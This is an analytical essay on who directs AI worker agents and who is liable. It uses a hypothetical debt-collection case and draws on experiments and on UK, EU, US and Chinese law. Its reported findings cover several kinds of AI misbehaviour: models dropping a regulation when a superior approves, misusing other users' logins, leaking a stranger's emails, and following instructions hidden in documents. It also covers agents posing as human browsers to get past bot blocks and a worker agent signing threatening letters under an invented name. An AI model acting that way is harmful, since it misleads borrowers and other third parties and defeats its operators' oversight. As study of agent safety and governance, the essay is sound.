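Fukui planned only the two comparisons of the index in advance and found the other two while exploring the data. Hidden orchestrators also spoke about 160 fewer words in public than their workers, while visible leaders spoke about 195 more than theirs.

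None of this affected the code review. Teams found at least one planted error in all 125 trials, however they were arranged. They caught the contradiction 99.2% of the time, the security hole 98.4% and the monitoring 100%.

### What the index measured

The whole rise in the index came from private messages. Based on the published averages, teams with a hidden orchestrator used slightly fewer protective words than teams with a visible leader (about 141 versus 150), which lowers the index. They used almost the same number of sexual words. If all five agents acted equally often, private messages made up about 18% of actions under a hidden orchestrator and 9% under a visible leader, and Emma accounts for half the gap.

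Emma may simply have been following the hidden orchestrator's prompt, which included the sentence "Your statements are not directly visible to members." An agent with that instruction has little reason to speak publicly. The comparison with the workers also cannot separate the effects of role and personality, because Emma always had the leading role. Even as a visible leader, Emma wrote privately about four times as often as the rest of the team.

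The result for the workers is more relevant to the debt case, because their prompts gave them no such reason to write privately. They still did so almost twice as often as agents with no leader. But the teams also received different messages, with a visible leader's team getting a signed summary and a hidden orchestrator's team getting edited text and an unexplained change of policy. In such a threatening scenario, an anonymous policy notice might well prompt some private comment. To isolate the effect of knowing who is in charge, a researcher would have to send every team the same text and change only the name on it.

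Fukui, a psychiatrist, describes the workers as "contaminated" and the orchestrator as dissociated. A gap between private thought and public conduct may be a sign of distress in a patient, but a language model may just be using private messages to work something out. Fukui acknowledges that the paper's "internal states" are keyword measures, not clinical concepts, and that nobody has systematically checked the keywords against human judgement. The title also describes the lower count of protective words as hidden orchestrators suppressing protective behaviour, even though the index treats a lower count as a sign of less dissociation.

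Fukui interprets the perfect code reviews as evidence that tests of output miss a hidden disturbance, but they could equally mean that hiding the orchestrator did no harm. We can't tell which, because the model found the task too easy for any difference between the arrangements to show. The scoring was also loose, since it counted keywords and found some in all 60 clean specifications. These averaged 24.6 matches, compared with 46.2 for specifications with planted errors. For the monitoring problem, the two averages were closer, at 20.5 and 28.6, so a "detection" there may have been general talk about privacy.

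Fukui registered the study's plan the day after he finished collecting data on the group scenario, but says that no analysis had begun. Tests of a second model, Llama 3.3, stopped after 26 pilot runs in which error detection fell from 89% to 11%. The paper does not compare hidden and visible leaders for that model, so the fall is not evidence about hidden control. There seem to be no published replications yet.

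The largest difference between the experiment and the debt case is that the building's automated system, not Emma, made the improper demands. The experiment therefore did not test whether workers are more likely to obey an improper order when they don't know who gave it. It gives fair evidence that an agent's role and the messages it receives affect how much it writes in private, but only weak evidence that a hidden controller makes its workers less safe.

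Some current products also hide less than the experiment did. According to OpenAI's documentation for its multi-agent service, each worker has a name such as "/root/reviewer", which shows its place below the root agent. Workers can request a list of all the agents in the tree, with the last task each one received. A worker can therefore discover that an orchestrator exists, but the name "/root" does not identify the lender or the manager.

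### A superior's approval can make an agent more willing to break a rule

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) came closer to testing an improper order. The researchers set up twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant and told them about an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. They then added a message from someone in authority and counted how often the assistant still recommended a certified supplier.

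They tested each model with four levels of information about fines, for 48 combinations of model and information level. When a manager had given general permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of them. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance even more. Under that policy, five models complied in no more than 4% of cases, however large the fine.

The prompts in these tests said only that the state had enacted a regulation "covering" such purchases. When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and did not mention fines or pressure, most of the models complied every time. None of the twelve models is among today's strongest. Even so, the result suggests a risk in telling workers who is in charge, because a worker that learns that the manager approved an order may become more willing to carry it out, including when the order is unlawful.

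Employees who merely claimed authority had less success than those who said they were in a hurry. When the fine was small and the employee cited a deadline, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time. GPT-OSS complied in 9% of cases when the employee cited a deadline, but still complied in 67% when the employee said "I'm making the call".

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that rank made no difference. Across eight models, agents followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, and a casual remark by a few colleagues was as effective as an executive's order. This result may differ from that of Okamoto and colleagues because they measured willingness to break a rule to save money, rather than conformity to a norm. Neither result suggests that a model will examine an order more carefully because it knows the order came from the top of the organization.

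Labels can affect how much influence a message has, even when its content stays the same. *Belief in Authority* (2026) controlled what agents said in a discussion and still found a bias towards those with authoritative roles. These agents kept their positions while the others gave way. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that human experts influence models more than other language models do. If these findings apply here, an instruction headed "from the legal team" could have more effect on the fourth worker than the same words from the orchestrator.

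False labels also influence agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested the reverse case, in which an orchestrator sees each worker's model family when choosing among workers. The orchestrator obtained a risky response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful labels and 74.6% with swapped labels.

### An experiment in which a name prevented misuse

The strongest evidence for giving worker agents more information concerns passwords. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve several people and keep a shared memory. An agent working for Bob may find Alice's password there and use it to change Alice's booking, even if no one has attacked the system.

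In a deliberately difficult test, the researchers replaced the user's login with somebody else's and presented it as an ordinary record. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, each used the wrong person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 tasks. The researchers also wrote the login as a short note about an earlier session, with or without the owner's name. Across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes contained names, the models misused the login in 92 runs without names and one run with them. Three of the models hardly ever misused the login in this format even without names, so the improvement came from the other four.

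The name seems to help because the agent can compare it with the name of the person it is serving. Agents misused labelled logins in 9 of 95 runs when the prompt left out the user's identity, compared with 1 of 390 when the prompt included it. A worker therefore needs to know whose authority it is using and whom it is working for.

Where the owner's name appeared in the record also mattered. A tag at the end reduced the number of logins Claude Sonnet 5 misused only from 31 to 28 out of 35, while putting the name at the start reduced it to 3. A general instruction to use only the user's own passwords reduced it to 25.

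This protection disappeared when the name was wrong. When the record began by naming the current user as the owner of someone else's login, one model misused that login in 32 of 35 tasks and another in 30, about as often as with no label. So and colleagues conclude that the name must come from an authenticated session, meaning that software that has checked who logged in should write it.

The experiment suggests that a worker can use information about people when the comparison is easy. To check who owns a password, a worker only has to see whether two names match. The fourth worker would have to decide whether "use every available pressure" goes beyond what the orchestrator may ask, and the experiment does not show that workers can judge harder cases like this.

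### Checking an order, refusing it and reporting it

Software outside the model can do part of the checking more reliably than the worker. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives an example in which a user, Alice, lets a planning agent read a document, and the planner passes that permission to a reading agent. The document contains a malicious instruction to deploy the company's code. The instruction may influence the reading agent, but the system blocks any attempt to deploy the code because Alice's permission for this task covered only reading.

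Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, think that security should assume an attacker completely controls what the model writes. On that assumption, telling the worker anything is useless as a defence, and only outside checks help. Both work for VotalAI, which sells such checks. In their simulations, a compromised worker with a general-purpose login could perform all 8,100 available actions, compared with an average of 1.5 when their checking software was in place. Each check took 2.6 microseconds. They also found that three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) do not, by default, record whom an agent acts for.

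Like signed credentials, such software could stop the fourth worker from writing to employers, but not from threatening the borrowers on its list. If the worker knows that the lender's policy forbids threats and that the orchestrator cannot change the policy, it has a reason to reject an order to threaten borrowers.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the company wants them to behave, supports telling worker agents who directs them. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", such as operators and users, and consider the interests of other people in a conversation without treating them as principals. A model can apply that distinction only if it can tell whether a message comes from a principal. Claude should also be open about declining a task, as a "transparent conscientious objector", instead of quietly doing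 it badly.

A refusal may accomplish little if the worker reports it only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator could give the same 250 borrowers to a new worker, and the manager would see only that the letters had gone out. The worker therefore needs a way to reach someone at the lender directly.

An agent that has all this information may still not use it. In aviation, an "authority gradient" is a difference in rank so steep that junior crew do not voice their concerns. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because they tend to please and to follow instructions. They want agents to have enough "cognitive friction" to question a request, or ask a human about it, when it is technically allowed but doubtful in context. Disclosure could give the worker agent grounds for doubt, but its developer or operator would still have to train or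 instruct it to act on them.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe agents that had an owner's profile in their instructions and still did most of what strangers asked. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead them. In one case a stranger claimed to be short of time, and an agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Because the study looked for weaknesses, it does not measure how often agents fail in normal use. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with several people, found no demonstrated control that reliably stops assistants from taking consequential actions on invalid authorisation.

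### Cost, privacy and false authority

A sentence that names the operator takes almost no compute to process, even for thousands of workers. The greater drawback is probably lost work. When So and colleagues gave agents only the correct user's passwords, notes that named the owner led to three to five fewer completed tasks per model, out of 35. The note format may explain part of this drop, because agents also looked up passwords again more often when the notes had no names. In the debt case, the equivalent loss would be lawful reminders that a worker refuses to send.

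Information given to a worker can also leak to the people it writes to. One agent that Shapira and colleagues tested treated a stranger's request to meet its owner as suspicious and refused it, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process. The lender could keep its workers from leaking the manager's name by telling them only the manager's role and recording the name in its audit trail.

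False claims of authority are a more serious problem. If a worker learns to obey anything that appears to come from the manager, an outsider has a reason to imitate the manager. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a label showing an instruction's source depends on the software that runs the agent, and that an attack on this software could falsify the label. There is also no standard way yet to verify the authority of another company's agent, so a supplier's worker would have to rely on what the lender's orchestrator told it.

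It is also possible that disclosure makes little difference to output. Fukui's code reviews are consistent with this but do not establish it, because every team scored close to perfect. The purchasing experiment suggests a worse possibility, that disclosure makes improper orders more effective. The lender's wording may therefore matter as much as whether it discloses at all. "The manager has approved this" encourages obedience, while "the manager may set targets but may not authorise threats" gives the worker a limit to apply.

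### The comparison with a director's independent judgement

Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgement. Directors may take advice, and they may keep to an agreement the company has properly made, even if it restricts their later choices. They may not simply do what a major shareholder tells them. A director sued for blind obedience may have to pay compensation, which a worker agent cannot do.

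The duty is hard to perform without knowing who is asking. A lender's demand, a solicitor's advice and a founder's wish deserve different treatment because the people behind them have different interests and powers. When the chief executive of Kids Company argued against cutting staff, for example, the trustees knew the argument was hers and could question her about it.

Giving worker agents the whole of this duty would be a mistake. The lender does not want each of its four workers to decide independently whether collecting overdue debts is good for the business. A worker agent is closer to an employee, who must follow lawful and reasonable instructions but need not follow unlawful ones. Anthropic's constitution similarly tells Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without requiring a justification.

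The worker could have a narrower duty to recognise when an order exceeds the powers of whoever gave it, and to stop until someone with the necessary powers has reviewed it. This requires less judgement than a director needs, but more information than an ordinary worker agent now receives.

### What to tell the fourth worker

The lender could give each of its four workers the following information with the task:

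| Subject | What the worker would read | Purpose |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Operator | The lender's name and company number | The worker knows whom it represents and has no need to invent Daniel Marsh |
| Source of the goal | The collections manager, whose login the system has checked | The worker can compare later messages with a confirmed source |
| Source of the task | The orchestrator, which may divide the work but may not change the rules on letters | A harsher instruction from the orchestrator does not override the rules |
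| Limits | Send reminders and offer repayment plans. Do not mention home visits or employers | The worker has a definite rule to apply |
| Borrowers' documents | Information only. Nothing in them is an instruction | The hidden text in the hardship form has no authority |
| Objections | A tool that holds the letter and alerts the compliance officer | A report does not have to pass through the orchestrator |

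The lender's software should write these entries, because an orchestrator that passed on an improper order could also misstate its own powers. The password experiment suggests that the source should appear at the start of each item the worker reads, so the hardship form would begin with the words "borrower's document". A general warning at the top of a long prompt would probably work less well.

The worker does not need the manager's name, the manager's conversation with the orchestrator or the other 750 accounts. It would also be better off without the £300,000 target and the month-end deadline, because no individual letter depends on them and Okamoto and colleagues found that time pressure was the most effective way to make a model ignore a rule.

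This information would help most if the orchestrator added the threat, since the worker could see that the order broke a rule the orchestrator had no power to change. It might help against the hidden text, but models sometimes follow planted instructions even when warned not to. It would probably help least if the manager ordered the threats, because the order would come from the person whose authority the system had confirmed. In that case, the lender would still need a filter or a human reader to check the worker's messages before they were posted.

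The lender could test whether the disclosure works before any borrower receives a letter. It could run the workers on old accounts in four versions, with a proper or an improper order and with the sources shown or hidden. It would need to run each version many times, counting threats, reports to the compliance officer and refusals to send lawful reminders.

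## Telling people who directs an agent

A worker agent that has been told it acts for the lender could still sign its letters "Daniel Marsh". Whether to tell people outside the system is a separate decision, and their reasons for needing the information vary.

The debt case already includes a user (the manager) and someone affected by an agent's decisions (the borrower). Suppose the fourth worker also orders £400 of printing from a print shop, and the orchestrator decides which borrowers a human call handler at the lender must ring each day. The print shop is then the other party to a deal, and the call handler is an employee whose work is managed by software.

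| Person | What they need to know | What they could then do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manager | Whose interests, besides the lender's, influence the agent's choices | Discount its advice, change its settings or switch to another product |
| Print shop | Who will pay, and whether the agent may place the order | Check the buyer's credit, refuse the order, or sue for the money |
| Borrower | Which company is responsible, and who there can change the decision | Dispute the debt, complain, or go to court |
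| Call handler | Who set the targets, and who can overrule the software | Question an instruction or appeal against a penalty |

The words "you are dealing with an AI" would not tell any of the four what they need to know.

### How the law treats a hidden buyer

Courts are most familiar with the print shop's position, because merchants have long traded through human agents who do not reveal whom they represent. Lawyers call the person behind such an agent an undisclosed principal.

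In the leading case, *Siu Yin Kwan and Another v Eastern Insurance Co Ltd* (1993), the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court, held an insurer liable to employers whom its policy did not mention. Another company, acting for the employers, had taken out the liability insurance in its own name. In September 1983 a typhoon capsized the *Barquentine Osprey* off Hong Kong, and two of the crew died. Their representatives won $242,000 from the employers, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Siu Yin Kwan and another v. Eastern Insurance Co. Ltd*.

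Lord Lloyd's judgment in that case summarised the law, and the Court of Appeal's *Berge Bulk Shipping PTE Ltd v Taumata Plantations Limited & Ors* (2025) repeats his summary:

- The undisclosed principal can sue on the contract, and the other side can sue the principal. This applies only if the human agent had actual authority to make the contract and intended to act for the principal.
- The human agent can also sue and be sued.
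- Any defence that the other side has against the human agent also works against the principal.
- The contract, or the circumstances around it, may show that the human agent was the only party.

Once the other side discovers the principal, it must choose whether to sue the principal or the agent. It cannot recover from both or change its choice later. A contract's wording can also prevent the principal from suing. *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine* (Dempster, 2022) gives the example of contracts that described the human agent as "owner" or "proprietor".

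Judges often call the doctrine anomalous, because a contract normally requires two parties who show each other that they intend to deal. The legal scholar Tan Cheng-Han defends it, arguing that businesses usually do not care whether someone stands behind the person they deal with. Dempster replies that this explains only one side of the bargain, since the hidden principal never showed the other party any intention to contract. He thinks the rule probably came from merchants' customs in the 17th or 18th century and that lawyers should accept it as an exception.

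American law also has a category between disclosed and undisclosed principals. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that a principal is "unidentified" if the other side knows that the human agent represents somebody but not whom. The human agent is then a party to the contract too, as with an undisclosed principal. If the human agent names the principal and has authority, only the principal and the other side are parties to the contract. So a human agent who wants to avoid personal liability has a good reason to name the principal.

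### When the agent that places the order is software

If Daniel Marsh were a real freelance debt collector who had ordered the printing in his own name, the shop could sue either him or the lender. But Marsh does not exist, and the worker agent that invented him is not a legal person. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so a court would probably regard the order as the lender's own. That would mean the shop has a contract with the lender without knowing it.

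The rule for human agents therefore protects the shop less when the agent is software. A seller who knows nothing about the principal can at least sue the person who placed the order, and that person can avoid liability by naming the principal. When an AI agent places the order, there is no such person to sue, and the agent has no liability of its own that would give it a reason to name the lender. If the agent wrote only "I am an AI assistant ordering for a client", the principal would be unidentified instead of undisclosed, but the shop still would not know whom to bill.

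A spending limit could cause a further dispute. Suppose the lender had capped print orders at £200. If the software is the lender's instrument, the cap is an internal matter, so the £400 order probably binds the lender. If a court instead borrowed the rules for human agents, the answer might depend on the country. English law requires actual authority, which would help the lender. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) would help the shop, because an undisclosed principal cannot rely on instructions that limit the agent more than the other side would reasonably expect. A principal may also be liable for an unauthorised deal if it knew that the agent's conduct might mislead others and took no reasonable steps to warn them. This could cover a manager who saw orders going out in Marsh's name and did nothing.

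Proof would be different too. *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd* quotes a test under which the human agent must have intended, when making the contract, to act for the principal. Asking what a worker agent intended would not be useful, so a court would have to look at its instructions and the account that paid for it. But a court could easily infer that somebody was behind the order, because software does not need printing for itself. With a human agent or a company, proving this can be the main difficulty, as *Berge Bulk* shows.

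Three owners of New Zealand forests exported logs on ships that TPT Shipping chartered in its own name. To have two cargoes released in India without the usual documents, TPT Shipping promised to compensate Berge Bulk, which had supplied the ships, for any resulting loss. TPT Shipping later became insolvent, and Berge Bulk sued the exporters as undisclosed principals. The exporters had paid the freight, and a contract described TPT Shipping as acting "for and on behalf of" them.

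The Court of Appeal still sided with the exporters in July 2025. A letter had told them that the new company would keep the risks of chartering separate, which was inconsistent with the company acting as their agent. "For and on behalf of" could mean "for the benefit of". The ruling decided only whether an English court could hear the case, so the evidence never went to a full trial. But the reasoning suggests that if the lender set up a subsidiary to run the agents, and the subsidiary bought the printing on its own account, the print shop would have no claim against the lender, even if the shop had been told that the lender benefited from the order.

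### Riedl and Desai's disclosure problem

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a "disclosure problem" in which computer scientists usually think about an agent and its user, and leave out the third party the agent deals with. In its example, bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and no one to charge. The restaurant might want to refuse resellers but welcome an agent booking for a regular customer, which it can do only if it knows whom each agent represents.

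They propose training agents to disclose who directs them, as an extension of the honesty that developers already train for. They do not think every sale needs a new notice, because a shop that takes card payments already learns who is paying, or at least which bank backs the payment. The information gap is largest when an agent negotiates, reserves or promises something before anyone pays. The print shop would be safe if it asked for payment in advance, but the borrower receives a demand and has no payment details to check.

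Their 2026 article addresses the narrower question of whether the third party needs to know that an AI agent is acting. They concede that agency law does not require disclosure but recommend it anyway, because it would address fears about secret dealings and let a business refuse agents that game its rules.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that knowing whether an AI is acting is separate from knowing whom it acts for. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts, and Amazon complained that its activity was disguised as a person's browsing. Amazon could see whose account was in use, but not that software was using it. According to Desai and Riedl, a US judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before any trial, in March 2026. The borrower has the opposite problem, because even if the letter were labelled as AI-written, she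 would not know whose AI wrote it.

### Whose interests the agent serves

The user also needs disclosure to detect what Stocker and Lehr call a "double agent". In Riedl and Desai's example, a shopper wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The price is within budget, so the shopper sees no reason to complain. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to act for the principal's benefit.

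They find the same risk in how models prioritize instructions. OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models ranked the deploying company's instructions above the user's. In one example, a shop's assistant steers a customer away from a competitor's product. That is reasonable when the assistant openly works for the shop, but an agent that claims to shop for the customer would mislead them if it secretly followed similar instructions.

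The manager could lose money in the same way. If the supplier of the lender's agents earned a commission from the print shop, the lender might pay £400 for work that another shop would do for £350.

Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their Stanford brief, would give developers and deployers four duties towards users:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
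2. Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. Use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

They include the other three duties because they doubt that disclosure is enough. A user may lack the time or skill to assess a conflict of interest, may have no better product to switch to, and usually cannot see the options the agent rejected. They want Congress to impose these duties on developers because the common law is unlikely to do so. Congress would start with sectors such as health and finance where professionals already owe similar duties.

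The Restatement also sets a strict standard for consent to a conflict. The human agent must disclose every material fact, and the principal must agree to a specific transaction or to a type of transaction that both could expect. A sentence in the terms of service such as "we may receive commissions" would probably not meet this standard.

The brief's proposal on identification would help the borrower more than a duty of loyalty would. An agent often presents its user's login, so the bank or shop it deals with sees only the user. Under the proposal, the bank or shop could verify who the user is, which company deployed and controls the agent, and what the user has authorised.

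### What the law requires people to be told

Most laws written for AI require notice that an AI system is in use. The laws that require a company to give its name are older and more general.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must learn | Date |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal directly with an AI system | That it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
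| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Employees, and people about whom a high-risk system helps to make decisions | That the system is in use | Originally 2 August 2026, with a postponement to December 2027 proposed |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who find work through digital platforms | That automated systems monitor them or make decisions, and the main criteria | Deadline for national laws: 2 December 2026 |
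| EU and UK data protection law | People whose data an organisation uses | The organisation's identity and contact details, and any significant decisions it fully automates | 2018 |
| UK trading disclosure rules | Recipients of a company's letters and order forms | The company's registered name, number and address | 2015 |

Article 50 requires the provider to design the system so that it tells people they are dealing with an AI, but the duty does not extend to naming whoever gave the agent its orders. An agent could therefore comply by writing "I am an AI assistant" under an invented name. It is also unclear whether a letter that invites no reply counts as dealing directly with a person.

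The Platform Work Directive comes closest to what the call handler needs. A platform must give workers access to a contact person who can explain an automated decision, and only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. But the directive protects people who work through a platform, such as delivery riders, and the call handler is an ordinary employee of a lender. If she worked in the EU, the AI Act would require her employer to tell her about a high-risk system that allocated her work based on her behaviour, but not to name the manager who set the targets.

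In Britain, the Daniel Marsh letters already break the law, because a company must put its registered name on its business letters, including electronic ones. The lender's order to the print shop should have carried the name too. If the lender sued on that contract, a court could dismiss the claim if the missing name had cost the shop money. These rules don't mention AI, but they would help the borrower more than Article 50 would. To find out who owns the lender, she would need the company register.

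The United States has no comprehensive federal law on agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a patchwork of state laws, many of them about narrow matters such as deepfakes and chatbots. Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one focused on transparency. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something, but the law does not require disclosure of whose bot it is. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would have agent providers register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In August 2026 it was still a discussion draft, and it did not oblige registered companies to adopt the identity standards it called for.

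China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The hidden part of the label must include the name or code of the company that provides the AI service, which may not be the company that gave the instructions. Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary.

### What deployed agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which seems to be the most recent broad survey, documents 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Only seven publish stable technical details that let a website recognise their traffic, and six imitate an ordinary person's browser and internet connection. One product, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past systems designed to block bots and browses "like a human".

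These figures come from public documents up to the end of 2025. The researchers did not test how the agents behave, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that the lack of disclosure makes it harder for retailers to detect fraud and to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

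The survey also found that platforms where businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to those businesses. This makes some sense, because the platform does not know whom an agent will contact. But it would let the lender, which gains most from the borrower's uncertainty, decide what to tell her. A notice naming only the platform would be accurate but would send the borrower to a company that knows nothing about her debt.

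### Whether people use what they are told

People rarely read long notices. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. If the lender put a list of its suppliers and models behind a link, probably about as few people would read it.

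A short notice at the right moment can have a large effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots sold as much as experienced staff when they did not identify themselves, but purchases fell by more than 79% when they said at the start that they were machines. Customers may have become more used to AI since then, but the result suggests why companies are reluctant to disclose voluntarily that they use it.

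The experiment does not show that the customers made better decisions, since the chatbot was as good at selling as the experienced staff. Some people may have hung up simply because they disliked machines. The experiment also tested only a notice that the caller was an AI, and naming the company responsible could have a different effect. A borrower who recognises her lender's name might take a genuine letter more seriously, and could report a threatening one to the right place.

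### Privacy, trade secrets and too many notices

A principal can have good reasons to stay hidden. A company that wants to buy ten neighbouring plots of land may use a human agent because the owners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. The undisclosed principal rule allows this, and it would be odd to prohibit the same purchase only because software made the offers. Someone who sends an agent to compare clinics may have even better reasons to stay anonymous until she books. The other side of a deal may not need to know the principal's name until the principal takes on an obligation.

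That argument does not help the lender, which already knows the borrower's name, address and debts and is using them to demand money. The borrower needs the company's name and a way to reach someone who can withdraw the letter. She does not need the name of the manager, who might receive abuse if identified. The call handler has a stronger claim to know which manager set her targets, because she works for the same organisation and may need to challenge those targets.

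Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies might argue. The lender's system prompt may contain methods competitors would like to copy, and a supplier may want to keep its commission rate confidential. But protecting this information doesn't require hiding which company is responsible or that a commission exists. A user who wants to know how much the commission affected a choice would need more detail, which an independent auditor could check without publishing it.

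Notice fatigue is a reason to put the information where people already look, such as the signature on a debt letter, the buyer's name on an order form, or the contact details on a work schedule. The lender could replace "Daniel Marsh" with its own name, a telephone number that a person answers, and a line saying that an AI system wrote the letter. A reference number could hold further details, such as the worker agent's identifier, for the few borrowers who need to trace the letter.

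## Placing liability in a chain of agents

A claimant who proves that someone ran a company without sitting on its board must still show that this person is liable, just as a borrower who traces a threatening letter to a company must still show that the company owes her something. A court can order the person to pay and ban them from running companies.

### What a shadow director owes the company

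English judges have disagreed about whether a shadow director must be loyal to the company, as an appointed director must. In *Ultraframe*, Mr Justice Lewison thought that a person who met the statutory definition owed loyalty only if they had also taken on that obligation, through a relationship of trust and confidence with the company. Witney observes that hidden controllers seem unlikely to take it on voluntarily.

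Mr Justice Newey took a stricter view in *Vivendi v Richards* (2013), which concerned £10 million that a company had paid out over two years. According to Walker Morris (2014), the company's only appointed director was merely the "legman" of a man called Richards. Newey reasoned that taking on a role can imply accepting its responsibilities, whatever the person privately intended. A shadow director will therefore typically owe a duty of good faith, at least for the instructions he gives.

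Suppose a founder who has left the board tells the directors to sell the company's vans to her brother at half price. Under *Vivendi*, she breaches her duty by giving the instruction. Under *Ultraframe*, the company would first have to show that she had undertaken to be loyal to it.

In 2015, Parliament amended section 170(5) of the Companies Act so that the general duties apply to shadow directors "where and to the extent that they are capable of so applying". The official notes to the amending statute, the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* (2015), describe this as a new starting point for the courts.

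Witney thinks the wording may go too far. The duty to avoid conflicts of interest can cover a business opportunity that a director comes across in her spare time. An appointed director can ask the board for permission to pursue it, but a shadow director probably does not know she is one. An investor who feared such a duty might call in a loan instead of helping a struggling board.

A later decision, *Standish v The Royal Bank of Scotland*, eased this worry. Mr Justice Trower held that someone does not owe the full range of duties merely because they are a shadow director. As Corporate Law and Governance (2019) reports, he pointed out that a person can become a shadow director by giving instructions about only part of a company's affairs. This approach would suit agent systems, where control is usually divided.

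### Wrongful trading and disqualification

Shadow directors can also be liable for wrongful trading. Under section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986, a liquidator must show that the director knew, or should have concluded, that the company had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. The court can then order the director to contribute to the company's assets. The director has a defence if they took every step a reasonably diligent person would have taken to limit creditors' losses.

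A court can also disqualify an unfit director of an insolvent company, including a shadow director, for between two and fifteen years. Since 2015, section 8ZA of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 has also let courts ban the person on whose instructions an appointed director misbehaved, if that director has been disqualified.

Section 8ZA does not require a habit of obedience or control of most of the board, so it is closer to what a rule for agents would need.

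### Directors who only obeyed

An appointed director remains liable even if someone else made every decision. In the Privy Council's *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others* (2015), Michael Taylor was the sole director of a Bahamian investment fund. The owners of an Ecuadorian banking group controlled the fund through him. Between December 1995 and March 1996, while the group's banks were failing, Taylor carried out three deals on the owners' instructions. The fund gave up cash, loans and shares with a face value of about $192 million in exchange for securities in the failing group.

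Taylor received only $2,500 a year, according to Mondaq, but the low fee did not reduce his duties. A nominee director may not surrender his discretion "however paltry the amount he may be paid", as quoted in vLex's *Central Bank Of Ecuador And Others v Conticorp SA And Others*. Taylor would have breached his duties even if every instruction had benefited the fund. He also could not plead ignorance of the assets' value, because the court treated him as knowing whatever the people instructing him knew.

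The controllers were liable too, because they had dishonestly assisted Taylor's breach. The Privy Council judged their honesty by ordinary standards, not their own. Under that approach, a person can be dishonest if he suspects something is wrong and deliberately avoids asking. JHA's *privy council reverses findings of fact in dishonesty case* reports that the fund could recover $191 million. The decision came 19 years after the last deal, and two lower courts had cleared the controllers.

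The fund could prove Taylor's breach fairly easily, but he was unlikely to have $191 million. The controllers were more likely to have the money, but to hold them liable the fund had to prove that they were dishonest.

### China's rules on actual controllers

China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, explicitly covers hidden controllers. It defines an "actual controller" as someone who can control a company's conduct through investment, an agreement or some other arrangement. Under article 180, a controlling shareholder or actual controller who is not a director but in practice runs the company's affairs owes the same duties of loyalty and diligence as a director.

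If a controlling shareholder or actual controller instructs a director or senior manager to do something that harms the company or its shareholders, Article 192 makes the two jointly and severally liable. The claimant can recover the whole loss from either of them, and whichever one pays can seek a contribution from the other.

A claimant under article 192 has to prove a harmful instruction, but not a habit of obedience. The article would be a better model for agents than the shadow director test if it protected more than the company and its shareholders. Directors' duties in the UK have a similar limit. As an outsider, the borrower would have to rely on tort law, which covers wrongful harm even where there is no contract.

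### When there is no obedient director to sue

An agent system has nobody in Taylor's position. If the manager agent orders threats and the fourth worker agent writes them, the worker has no legal duty to breach and no money to pay damages. A claim modelled on the one against Taylor's controllers would also fail, because it requires a breach that the controllers assisted, so the law has to place the duty directly on a person or company.

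In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009), British Gas had sent a woman who owed it nothing a stream of computer-generated bills and threats to cut off her supply. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had produced them. England's Court of Appeal rejected this argument because people had programmed the computer and the system belonged to the company, and it let her harassment claim proceed. Harassment claims normally require at least two incidents, so a borrower who received only one letter might need another basis for suing.

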